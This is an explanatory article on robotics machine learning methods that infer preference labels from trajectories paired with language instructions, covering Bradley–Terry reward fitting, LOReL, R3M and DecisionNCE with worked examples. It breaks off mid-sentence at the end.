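# Learning preferences from trajectories paired with language instructions

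## Trajectories, instructions and preference labels

Learning preferences from trajectories paired with language instructions is a family of machine learning methods, most of them from robotics. Researchers start with recordings, each stored with a sentence that says what the person or robot in it was doing. They use these pairs to train a model that takes a recording and a sentence and returns a number, which should be higher the better the behaviour suits the sentence. A robot can then learn from that number. Other methods produce such a number by asking people which of two recordings is better. The methods described here instead get their comparisons by assuming that a recording made under one instruction serves that instruction better than recordings made under other instructions do.

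The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

### Three videos from a kitchen

Suppose someone wears a head camera while cooking and records three short videos, captioned "open microwave", "close microwave" and "take spoon". In *DecisionNCE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on kitchen videos with captions like these.

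Each video is a trajectory, a recorded course of behaviour. In the textbook definition, given in *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a trajectory is the list of transitions in an episode, each consisting of the state of the world, the action, the reward and the next state. A kitchen video contains only images, with no record of the reward or of how hard the hand pulled. A segment is part of a trajectory. The sentence stored with a trajectory is called its instruction, even when, as here, it is a caption that someone added afterwards.

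A policy is a rule that takes what the robot currently observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A language-conditioned policy also takes a sentence as input, so a robot arm in front of a half-open microwave can pull the door open or push it shut depending on the instruction.

A reward is a number that grades what happens at a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory, usually with later ones counted a little less, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. An ordinary reward is defined for one task, while a language-conditioned reward also takes the instruction as input, so the same video of the microwave door swinging open should get a high return under "open microwave" and a low one under "close microwave".

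People usually write the rewards for simulated tasks by hand, and their choice of formula can greatly affect how well a learning method performs. McLean and colleagues examined Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks whose maintainers had replaced the original reward formulas without documenting the change. For a task of picking up an object and placing it, the old reward climbed to around 1,200 per step, while the new one ran from 0 to 10. A learning method called PaCo had a success rate of 26% on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 74% on the same tasks with the new ones. Writing a reward is even harder outside a simulator, because the formula has to work from camera images. This is the main reason for wanting to learn a reward instead of writing one.

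### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning gets the reward from human judgements. The standard recipe goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and has three steps:

1. Compare. A person watches two segments of the robot's behaviour and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
2. Fit a reward. A neural network learns to give higher totals to the segments that people chose.
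3. Train a policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for behaviour that scores well under the fitted reward.

The improved policy produces new behaviour, people compare some of it, and the cycle repeats. If a robot is learning to open a microwave, early comparisons may depend on whether the gripper went near the handle, and later ones on whether the door opened fully. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep providing comparisons during training, because a policy trained on a fixed reward model tends to exploit the model's mistakes.

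In the first step, a person gives a preference label, marking one segment as better or the two as equal. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) write this label as 0 or 1, or as 0.5 for a tie.

Labeling preferences for one task takes a manageable amount of human time. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, with each clip lasting one or two seconds. Each answer took three to five seconds, for a total of half an hour to five hours. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,500 labels per policy for an Atari game.

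But those figures are per task, for short clips of simulated behaviour. Physical robots are slower, and their tasks take longer to watch. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected between 239 and 325 compared pairs for each of four real tasks, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate. For a fair comparison, they also wanted to give a rival reward model as many labels as their own method used. For the shorts task, they stopped at 1,336 labels because a full match would have been "prohibitively costly".

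The number of possible questions also grows much faster than the data. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that N segments make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand segments therefore make 499,500 pairs, which would take about 555 hours to watch at four seconds per pair. Not every pair needs a label, but a language-conditioned reward increases the number of possible questions further. An answer given for "open microwave" may be wrong for "close microwave", so the same pair of videos is a separate question under each instruction.

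Some comparisons are also hard to judge. Torne and colleagues describe two attempts at plating toast. In one, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast, so it is hard to say which attempt is better overall. They let annotators name the criterion they were using, such as speed or hygiene, and gave that name to the reward model as text. Robots trained this way succeeded in 75% of trials on average, compared with 33% or 34% for robots trained on a single overall verdict. This language-conditioned reward works on real robots, although people supplied all of its labels.

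Many researchers avoid the expense by not using human labelers. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, most robotics work on "human" preferences uses an oracle, a program that labels each pair using the simulator's true reward. This is fine for testing an algorithm, but it requires already having the reward that the method is supposed to supply. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can judge the pairs instead, but Liu and colleagues object that its labels are not guaranteed to be accurate.

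### From scores to probabilities

Fitting a reward to comparisons requires some link between the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Since neural networks more naturally produce numbers that can be negative, the usual practice is to let the network output a score and to take the exponential of the score as the strength. For trajectories A and B with scores a and b under the same instruction:

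P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference a − b. Christiano and colleagues score a trajectory by summing its predicted rewards over all steps. They compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings likewise gives the odds that one player beats the other.

Suppose the instruction is "open microwave", and the video of the door opening scores 2 while the video of the spoon scores 1. The probability that the door video is preferred is then e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 4 would give 0.98.

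Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the label favours A, y = 0 if it favours B and y = ½ for a tie. For one comparison,

loss = −[ y log P(A beats B) + (1 − y) log P(B beats A) ]

and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. If the label favours the opening video, the loss in the example is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the label favours the spoon video it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training will push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. A tie gives the lowest loss when the scores are equal.

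Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the uncorrected formula, the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The correction keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Raising both scores in the example by 100, to 102 and 101, leaves the probability at 0.73, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^c, which cancels. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant shift, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Doubling the scores to 4 and 2, however, changes the probability to 0.88.

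When the score depends on an instruction, the constant added to the scores can differ from one instruction to the next without affecting any probability, because both trajectories in a comparison share the instruction. Adding 100 to every score under "take spoon" and nothing to the scores under "open microwave" would leave the loss unchanged. So if a spoon video scores 5 and a microwave video scores 2, each under its own caption, this does not show that the spoon-taking was done better. Nor does any particular score mark the point at which a task counts as done. Christiano and colleagues handled the arbitrary constant by normalizing their learned rewards to an average of zero.

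The model cannot represent some sets of preferences. For example, if people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce that. Training still produces scores in such cases, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given enough data, these scores give the best approximation the model can give to the real preference probabilities, with most weight on the pairs compared most often in the data.

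### What "unlabelled" means

Authors who work without human comparisons often call their data "unlabelled", which is easy to misread. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the word describes pairs of segments that nobody has compared, and the method generates its own labels for them. That work trained a robot arm to lift a banana with 5 human preference labels and 2,000 unlabelled pairs, and to open a drawer with 10 human labels and 3,000 unlabelled pairs.

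For trajectories paired with instructions, "unlabelled" means that the data contain no preference labels or rewards. The data often lack recorded actions too, as kitchen videos do. They do have captions, which are labels in the everyday sense because somebody had to produce them.

Describing videos can take a lot of human work, as the kitchen captions show. According to EPIC-KITCHENS, the project behind the largest collection of such videos, each caption is the English version of a spoken narration. The people who had done the cooking watched their own footage, paused it and said in their native language what they had been doing. Three hired workers transcribed each narration, a translator put those not in English into English, and five more workers marked where each action began and ended. None of these people compared two videos, but the methods depend on their descriptions, so it is accurate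 to call this kind of learning "without human comparisons" but not "without human supervision".

Descriptions do have one large practical advantage over comparisons, which is that people have already made a great many of them for other purposes. Most of the experiments use one of four collections:

- EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains 100 hours of head-camera video from 45 home kitchens, cut into about 90,000 captioned actions.
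- Open X-Embodiment, which O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, assembled from 60 existing datasets, holds more than a million trajectories of 22 kinds of real robot, with language annotations.
- Meta-World, introduced in *Meta-World* (2019), is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as closing a door or opening a drawer, each with a hand-written reward.
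- LIBERO, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, consists of 130 simulated tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm remotely.

The sentences in these collections were produced in different ways. In EPIC-KITCHENS-100, narrators described actions that had already happened. In LIBERO, the designers generated each instruction from a template and specified a matching goal before a human operator demonstrated the task. Meta-World identifies its tasks by a code number, so anyone who wants instructions has to add them. *VLP* used the vision-language model GPT-4V to write several differently worded instructions for each task, and collected trajectories from scripted programs and random movements.

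## The argument from a matching instruction to a preference

Li and colleagues use the term "implicit preference" for a preference label inferred from the pairing of a trajectory and its instruction. Their example is a video captioned "open microwave", which is clearly a poor way to carry out "close microwave". They describe the assumption behind these labels as mild and expect it to hold in many cases. But it combines several assumptions, each of which can fail on its own.

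### Four premises

Take the opening video and the spoon video from the kitchen. The desired conclusion is that the opening video is the better of the two under the instruction "open microwave". A model can learn this from the captions if four premises hold:

1. Pairing: the stored instruction truly describes the trajectory. This holds if the video captioned "open microwave" shows the door opening. It fails if someone cut the video too late, so that the door is already open in the first frame and the cook only takes out a bowl.
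2. Competence: the trajectory is close to the best way of carrying out its own instruction. A cook who opens the door with one pull satisfies this. A cook with full hands who needs three tries with an elbow does not.
3. Exclusivity: trajectories recorded under other instructions serve this instruction less well. The spoon video does, because nobody in it touches the microwave. A video captioned "heat soup" may not, because the cook has to open the microwave to put the soup in.
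4. Visibility: the words and the recording contain enough to tell a match from a mismatch. A door swinging open in front of the camera is easy to see. If the cook opens the door while looking at the stove, the head camera records only the stove.

To see how the premises fit together, write q(A) for how well trajectory A really carries out "open microwave", and q* for the best that anyone could do. If A is the opening video and competence holds exactly, then q(A) = q*. No trajectory beats the best, so for any other trajectory B,

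q(A) ≥ q(B).

This makes A at least as good as B, but the two could still tie, because the cook in the soup video may open the door just as well. A strict preference also requires exclusivity, which puts q(B) below q*.

Real recordings are at most close to the best. Say that A falls short of q* by no more than ε, and that B falls short by at least δ. Then

q(A) − q(B) ≥ δ − ε,

and A is certain to be better whenever δ is larger than ε. On a scale from 0 to 10, a fumbled opening might deserve a 7 and the spoon video a 0, so the fumbled opening wins easily. But if the soup video contains a clean opening worth a 9, the inferred label is wrong, because it still favours the fumbled one. Competence therefore matters little when the other trajectory does something unrelated, and a lot when it includes the same task.

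A video must match its instruction to show the task being done well. If nobody opens the microwave, for example, the video cannot show a good way of opening it. Mismatch and poor execution are still worth separating because a new caption can fix a mismatch, while a clumsy attempt at opening the microwave needs a better recording.

Whether the preference is true doesn't depend on what the camera shows. The trajectory that opens the door is the better one even if the camera missed the door. But a model receives only the images and the words, and if these don't distinguish a match from a mismatch, they provide no basis for scoring one higher. The model may still lower its training loss by memorizing which kitchen goes with which caption, but this won't help it in a new kitchen.

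### Two trajectories or two instructions

The argument compares two trajectories under one instruction. This differs from comparing one trajectory under two instructions, such as asking whether the video of the microwave being opened suits "open microwave" better than "take spoon". Li and colleagues use both. They state the assumption that a video is preferred for its own instruction over other instructions, but their Bradley–Terry formula compares two segments under the same instruction.

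The difference matters because of the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose a model has learned these scores:

| | "open microwave" | "take spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening video | 2 | 0 |
| Spoon video | 1 | 3 |

Each column compares two videos under one instruction, and in both columns the matching video scores higher. The matching instruction also scores higher in both rows, but only because of the particular constants used here. Adding 100 to the "take spoon" column would give the opening video 100 there and only 2 under its own instruction. Comparing scores across a row requires them to mean the same thing under every instruction.

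Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, with a robot that learns from groups of attempts. Their algorithm rewards each attempt relative to the others in its group. They score the whole group under one shared instruction because different instructions would make the rewards "incomparable".

One solution is to add a fixed point to the scale. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model partly on pairs of trajectories with different instructions. For each pair, they picked one of the two instructions at random and labeled the trajectory that came with it as preferred. This label compares the two trajectories under one instruction only. But they also trained the model to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1, with a target of 0 throughout the mismatched trajectory. Zero progress means the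 same thing for every instruction, so it makes sense to compare these predictions across instructions.

### LOReL and R3M

Researchers were training models on matched and mismatched pairs of trajectories and instructions before anyone called the signal a preference. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduced the LOReL method. Its real-robot data were 3,000 short episodes of an arm at a desk with drawers, a cabinet and loose objects. The episodes came from another project's robot while it was still learning, so it often achieved nothing or did a task badly. Crowd workers then described each episode as a command.

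With such data, Nair and colleagues could not assume competence, so they assumed only that going from the start of an episode to its end completes the instruction that the worker wrote (the pairing premise). Their model is a classifier that takes the first image, a later image and an instruction, and estimates the probability R that the change between the images completes the instruction. The loss is −log R for a matched example and −log(1 − R) for a mismatched one, so an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the example is a match and 2.30 if it is not. Because each example has its own yes-or-no label, shifting all the outputs for one instruction would change the loss. This puts outputs for different instructions on a common scale, unlike scores learned only from comparisons.

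The method needs examples of failure, which it makes in two ways:

- It takes the first and last images of an episode with a different instruction.
- It takes the episode's own images in reverse order, so that the drawer in an "open the drawer" episode appears to close.

Swapping in other episodes produces some false negatives, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge, because two different sentences can describe the same task. In their robot data, the two most common instructions were "open the left drawer" (140 uses) and "open left drawer" (101 uses). If the sentences only have to differ, an episode captioned with one of these can be used as a failure for the other. Nair and colleagues found that the classifier still learned a useful reward.

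To use the reward, the robot predicts the images that various action sequences would lead to and carries out the sequence whose predicted result the classifier rates highest. In simulation, this succeeded 56% of the time across six tasks. Without the examples from other episodes, success fell to 27%, so the mismatched pairs taught the model much of what the words meant. Removing the reversed examples hardly mattered in simulation, where success was 55%, but on the real robot it cut success from 66% to 36%. The loss came entirely from opening drawers and moving a stapler, while reaching for a marker or the cabinet went as well as before. Nair and colleagues explain that reversed examples stop the model from just recognizing the objects in the scene, which is a greater danger with 1,600 real episodes than with 50,000 simulated ones.

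R3M applied the idea to a much larger and more varied set of videos. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, used Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of people cooking, socializing and assembling things, with a description for each clip. They wanted an image encoder, a network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers for a robot policy to use. One part of the training has the same inputs as LOReL: a first image, a later image and a sentence. But instead of answering yes or no, the model has to give the matched example a higher score than several rivals under the same sentence. The rivals are:

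- an earlier image from the same clip, because the score should rise as the task proceeds;
- images from three other clips in the same training batch, which R3M treats as mismatches.

The contrastive loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from one rival to several. If the matched example scores 2 and the four rivals each score 0, the matched example's share is e² / (e² + 4) = 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.43.

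R3M compares trajectories under one instruction, as in a column of the table above. The earlier image in the same clip serves the same purpose as LOReL's reversed episode, teaching the model about progress as well as objects. Across 12 simulated tasks, policies that used the encoder succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 53.2% without the language part of the training. These results show that matching videos to sentences produces useful image features, but not that the scores make a good reward, which Nair and colleagues left to future work. Li and colleagues, who list LOReL and R3M as predecessors, named the signal two years later.

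### How often the instruction is wrong

LOReL and R3M both depend on the pairing premise. Nair and colleagues tried to make this premise hold by telling crowd workers to describe only what the robot had completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, the right caption was "reach to the marker", not "pick up the marker". Workers could also write that the robot did nothing, or that they could not tell what it was doing. They discarded the episodes with such answers, which left 1,600 of the 3,000.

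With this cleaning, the robot succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 26% without it, over five tasks with ten trials each. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false captions, because workers wrote "do nothing" both when it was true and when they were unsure, and Nair and colleagues think the number of such episodes also crowded out the rarer instructions. In their simulation, where about 20% of the episodes completed no task and the captions came from the simulator's true state, the method worked without cleaning.

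Liang and colleagues provide evidence on a larger scale. They checked many existing datasets while assembling more than a million trajectories, and found two kinds of fault.

The more common fault is that the recording ends at the wrong time. People who steer a robot by remote control often keep recording after the task is done, typically until the arm has moved back towards its resting position. Liang and colleagues watched ten trajectories from each source and marked where the task was finished. They usually placed the end of the task 80% to 95% of the way through the recording, but as early as 70% for one dataset.

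The other fault is an instruction that doesn't match its trajectory. The worst case was SOAR, a dataset in which a robot practised by itself while a vision-language model proposed tasks and labelled the results as successes or failures. Many instructions were impossible in the scene or named a task already under way in the first frame, and many of the labels were wrong. Liang and colleagues used another vision-language model to check the first, middle and last frames of each trajectory, and removed 45% of the dataset based on its output. That figure depends on the filtering model's classifications, which they had tuned using a small set of hand-checked examples.

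They then used several sources to train the model only on preferences, not on predicting progress or success. These include SOAR, Galaxea (a large humanoid robot dataset), AutoEval (a set of automatic robot evaluations), and EPIC-KITCHENS, whose captions and end times they call "quite noisy". These four make up about 16% of their trajectories. Li and colleagues drew their implicit preferences from the same kind of kitchen video.

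This restriction makes sense when a recording ends at the wrong time. If a drawer is fully open at 80% of the recording and the arm then withdraws, a progress target that rises evenly to the last frame will be only 80% when the task is finished. A comparison needs only the right order, and the extra seconds don't change that order, because the recording is still a better example of opening a drawer than a video of someone taking a spoon.

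A wrong caption is more serious. If the video captioned "open drawer" shows someone wiping a table, the inferred label has no basis, and using the video only for preferences does not fix this. Noisy captions can still carry enough signal to be useful. Liang and colleagues report that training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped their model predict rewards for robots.

The premise is less likely to hold when a recording is cut into segments. Li and colleagues train on randomly chosen segments, each labeled with the caption of the whole video, so a segment labeled "open microwave" may show only a hand approaching the door.

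### Giving a failure a new instruction

A trajectory is most likely to mismatch its instruction when the instruction comes before the behaviour, because the attempt may fail. For example, a robot told to close the microwave may pull the door further open. If the recording keeps its original instruction, the method will treat it as a good example of closing a microwave.

Hindsight relabelling replaces the instruction with one that the attempt did fulfil. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, which *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) credits to Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017. Early in training, a robot rarely reaches the goal it was given, so it receives almost no reward. Treating the place it reached as the goal turns a failure into a success. This is easy when goals are positions, but when they are expressed in language, a person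 or a program has to work out which sentence the behaviour satisfies. *HIGhER* (2019) trained a model to write such sentences for unsuccessful attempts, without human data.

Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model for this while the robot is still learning. In one simulated task, a robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. Some of its attempts did fulfil other instructions, such as "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave". The method works as follows:

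1. The vision-language model looks at one failed attempt and decides whether it contains any meaningful behaviour.
2. If so, the model writes an instruction for it, using a list of the objects in the scene.
3. In a separate query, it grades every attempt in the group under this new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear.
4. The robot learns from these grades as well as from its success at the original task.

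After 60 training steps the robot closed the microwave 60% of the time, while the same learning algorithm without relabelling stayed at zero.

Relabelling supplies an instruction that is true of the trajectory, as the pairing premise requires. It doesn't by itself show that one trajectory is better than another, so Xu and colleagues need the extra grading step. Instruction matching assumes that the instruction is true and infers the comparison from it. The two methods can be combined, and in a sense they already were in LOReL, where crowd workers wrote "reach to the marker" for a failed attempt to pick it up.

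### Asking a judge instead

A person who watches both videos can prefer the soup video if it shows the microwave opened cleanly and the other shows it fumbled, or can call the two equal. Instruction matching fixes the label before anyone watches either video. It also gives no label for two videos captioned "open microwave", which a person can easily compare.

A vision-language model can provide the preferences instead of a person. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) show such a model two images from a robot's experience and a sentence describing the goal. The model first describes the images and compares how well each achieves the goal. A second query turns this answer into a preference label, and the method discards the pair if the model finds no difference. The remaining steps are standard. The trajectories don't need their own captions, because one sentence for the task is enough.

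But these judges make mistakes. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave the vision-language model Gemini three frames from each of two segments and compared its answers with the true preferences. On four simulated tasks, about 20% to 30% of its labels were wrong. Gemini labeled between 3% and 36% of the pairs equal, depending on the task, and policies did better when training left those pairs out. On average the policies succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 78% for policies trained the same way on true labels.

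Querying more than one model, several times each, can reduce the dependence on a single answer. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses both a language model, which receives the trajectories as sequences of numbers, and a vision-language model, which receives selected frames. It queries each model several times with the trajectories in different orders, then combines the answers according to how confident and consistent they are. The combined answer can also be that neither trajectory is clearly better.

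A judge must be queried for every pair, and Luu and colleagues needed about ten hours for 10,000 comparisons. Instruction matching needs no queries to label pairs once the captions exist. A judge makes errors by misreading the images, whereas instruction matching produces a wrong label when a caption is false, when the recorded behaviour is poor, or when a trajectory with another caption does the task just as well.

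## A training loss built from matched and mismatched pairs

DecisionNCE, which Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, turns implicit preferences into a training loss. R(A, l) is the sum of the rewards over a segment A under an instruction l. These sums are the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the segment captioned l counts as the winner. The formula doesn't specify how to compute a reward from images and words, or which stretch of each video to compare. Much of DecisionNCE answers these two questions.

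### The first image and the last

DecisionNCE has one encoder for images and one for sentences. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. All embeddings have the same length, so images and sentences can be treated as arrows in the same space. Li and colleagues compare two arrows by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They started training from the weights of CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions.

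They tried two kinds of reward. In the potential-based version, the reward for passing from one image to the next is the increase in similarity to the instruction. Suppose four successive images of a microwave door have similarities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.70 to "open microwave". The total over the segment is

(0.25 − 0.10) + (0.20 − 0.25) + (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

Each of the middle similarities appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same thing happens in a segment of any length. With S for cosine similarity,

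R(A, l) = S(last image, l) − S(first image, l)

The encoder therefore needs to process only two images per segment, however long the segment is. A robot also cannot raise its total by repeatedly opening and closing the door, because each closing cancels the gain from the previous opening. But a fumbled opening and a smooth one get the same total if they begin and end with the same images.

The word "potential" refers to a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Let o be the current image, o′ the next one, and γ the factor, slightly below 1, by which each later reward counts less than the one before. The reward can then take the form

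S(o′, l) − S(o, l) = (1 − γ) S(o′, l) + [γ S(o′, l) − S(o, l)]

By the theorem, adding a term like the one in square brackets to a reward never changes which policy is best. The best policy is therefore the same as if the robot received only (1 − γ) S(o′, l), a small reward at every step for being in a scene that matches the instruction.

The other version is the transition-direction reward. A photograph of a half-open microwave fits "open microwave" and "close microwave" about equally well, and only the change over time tells them apart. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the first image's embedding from the last one's and compare the difference with the sentence:

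R(A, l) = S(embedding of last image − embedding of first image, l)

Nothing cancels in this version, because the cosine of a sum is not the sum of the cosines. Li and colleagues define the total for the whole segment this way, without deriving it from rewards for single steps.

The two formulas are closely related. If every image embedding has length 1, the potential-based total equals the transition-direction total multiplied by the distance between the two image embeddings. Both versions therefore measure whether the scene is moving towards the instruction, but only the potential-based version also measures how far it has moved.

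Suppose, in two dimensions, that the instruction points east and the first image points north, at (0, 1). If the last image lies at (0.6, 0.8), the potential-based total is 0.60 and the transition-direction total is 0.95. If the segment ends much earlier, with the last image at (0.10, 0.995), the potential-based total drops to 0.10, but the transition-direction total rises to almost 1. The transition-direction formula can therefore score a segment in which a hand has barely started to pull the door as high as one in which the door ends up fully open.

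Li and colleagues also tested whether leaving out the middle of the segment is harmful. They trained versions of the transition-direction model that divided each segment into four or eight steps and summed the similarities for each step. Robot policies built on these versions sometimes did worse. Li and colleagues explain that many of the intermediate movements in a kitchen video are meaningless and add noise. But summing eight similarities also changes the loss by widening the range of possible totals from [−1, 1] to [−8, 8], so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra frames.

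### Choosing the two images

For each segment, the method picks a starting image at random from the whole video, then picks the last image, called the goal, at random from the images that follow. This produces segments of every length, which cover about a quarter of the video on average. About 15% of them cover more than half.

Earlier methods restricted the length more tightly. R3M always started in the first fifth of the video. LIV (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) learned about progress from neighbouring images. It treated each video as a reinforcement learning episode with a reward of 0 at the final frame and −1 everywhere else. A separate part of its loss matched only the final frame to the caption.

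Short segments provide little information for the potential-based reward. Two neighbouring images look nearly the same, so their similarities to any sentence almost cancel, and the total is close to zero whether or not the sentence matches. Li and colleagues show that longer segments tend to produce larger updates to the sentence encoder for this reason. They make the same argument for the transition-direction reward, but it is less convincing there. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the change, so a tiny movement can score as high as a big one. Their approximation also starts from a change of zero, which has no direction, so its cosine similarity is undefined.

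Random sampling has another effect, which Li and colleagues use to get the order of events without a separate loss. Later images are more likely to be goals. An image at position t in a video of h images becomes the goal only if the method first picks some earlier image i as the start, with probability 1/h, and then picks t from the h − i images after it. Adding up the possible starts gives

P(image t is the goal) = (1/h) × [1/(h − 1) + 1/(h − 2) + … + 1/(h − t + 1)]

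Each step forward in the video adds another positive term, so the probability keeps rising. For a video of five images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being drawn as the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of being the goal | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The goal probabilities add up to only 0.8 because the formula allows the fifth image to be the start, which leaves no later image to be the goal.

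With the potential-based reward, training on a matched pair raises the goal image's similarity to the caption and lowers the start image's. The first image in this example is never a goal, so training only lowers its similarity. The second is a start four times as often as it is a goal, and the fourth is a start and a goal almost equally often. The fifth is never a start because no image comes after it, so training only raises its similarity. As a result, similarity to the caption tends to rise through the video. With the transition-direction reward, the embeddings of later images tend to lie further along the direction of the caption.

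The method therefore learns from an image's position in the video as well as its content, and treats later images as better whether or not the task has advanced. In a video of 100 images, the last one is the goal more than seven times as often as the fiftieth, so the point at which a recording ends strongly influences what the method learns. If the cook has already turned away from the open microwave in the last few images, training ties those images most strongly to "open microwave". Liang and colleagues found that recordings often continue like this after the task is done.

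For mismatched pairs, training instead lowers the spoon segment's total under "open microwave". One way to do that is to raise the similarity between the segment's *first* image and "open microwave", even though that image has nothing to do with microwaves. Every other mismatched caption in the batch pulls on the image in the same way, so it ends up close to none of them in particular. Li and colleagues think this is appropriate, since a first image often gives no clue to the task. For example, a video captioned "open door" may not show a door at the start.

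Li and colleagues checked whether the first images of videos end up close together, using 100 randomly chosen kitchen videos. The images' average similarity to one another was 0.96 with the transition-direction reward and 0.44 with the potential-based one, compared with 0.08 for LIV. So they do end up close together, but they were already close in CLIP, with a similarity of 0.99, before any training on kitchen videos. Li and colleagues don't consider the CLIP figure comparable, because CLIP was not designed to match text and images at the level of tasks. Still, DecisionNCE started from CLIP, so the experiment shows that its training preserved a cluster, not that it created one. The first images were also far from the captions, with a similarity to the average caption of only 0.02 to 0.04, which is almost a right angle.

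### From one rival to a thousand

So far, the loss has contrasted the matched segment with only one mismatched segment. Training this way would waste most of the computation, because once the encoders have processed the segments and sentences, comparing every segment with every sentence takes very little extra compute. Li and colleagues draw a batch of 1,024 segments with their captions and contrast each matched segment with the other 1,023 at once. R3M did something similar with three other clips.

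A batch of three is enough to show how this works. The columns are instructions, the rows are segments, and each cell is the total reward for that combination:

| | "open microwave" | "take spoon" | "close microwave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Spoon segment | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Closing segment | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Under "open microwave", the scores are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. Their exponentials are 1.82, 1.11 and 0.82, which add up to 3.75. The matched segment's share is

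1.82 / 3.75 = 0.49

and the loss is −log 0.49, or 0.72. If all three scores were equal, the share would be one third and the loss 1.10.

This is the InfoNCE form of the contrastive loss, which gives the method the second half of its name. The share is the probability that the matched segment ranks first among all the segments, a stricter requirement than ranking above any one of the others. Training raises the matched segment's score in proportion to the share it still lacks, here 0.51, and lowers each mismatched segment's score in proportion to that segment's own share, here 0.30 for the spoon segment and 0.22 for the closing segment. The mismatched segment with the highest score is therefore lowered the most.

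In Li and colleagues' algorithm, the denominator of this term runs over the segments in the batch with the instruction held fixed, as in the column of the example. The term therefore still compares several trajectories by how well they suit one instruction, which is the comparison that the argument from implicit preferences supports.

The loss has a second term with the same numerator. The paper's diagram of the method arranges the rewards in a grid of segments and instructions, which suggests that this term's denominator sums over the instructions for a fixed segment. In the example, the top row holds the opening segment's scores under the three instructions, which are 0.6, 0.0 and −0.4. Its own caption therefore has a share of 0.52, with a loss of 0.65. Together the two terms give this pair a loss of 1.37, and the loss for the batch is the average over all pairs. CLIP's training uses the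 same two directions, as described in *Contrastive learning*, a documentation page for the OpenCLIP software.

The Bradley–Terry derivation justifies only the first term, because the second compares scores across instructions. But the second term helps put those scores on a common scale. If training raised every score under "take spoon" by 0.5, the first term would not change, but the "take spoon" score in the top row would rise relative to the "open microwave" score, and the second term would increase.

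One training step on a full batch uses about a million mismatched combinations, although the encoders process only 2,048 images and 1,024 sentences. Some of these combinations are not really mismatches, because a batch may well include both "open microwave" and "open the microwave". Li and colleagues accept these as noise. They trained for 20,000 steps, which took about nine hours on four A100 GPUs.

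### The limits of a bounded score

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which becomes a problem in a batch this large. With the transition-direction reward, the best imaginable result is a score of 1 for the matched segment and −1 for every rival. Even then, the matched segment's share would be only

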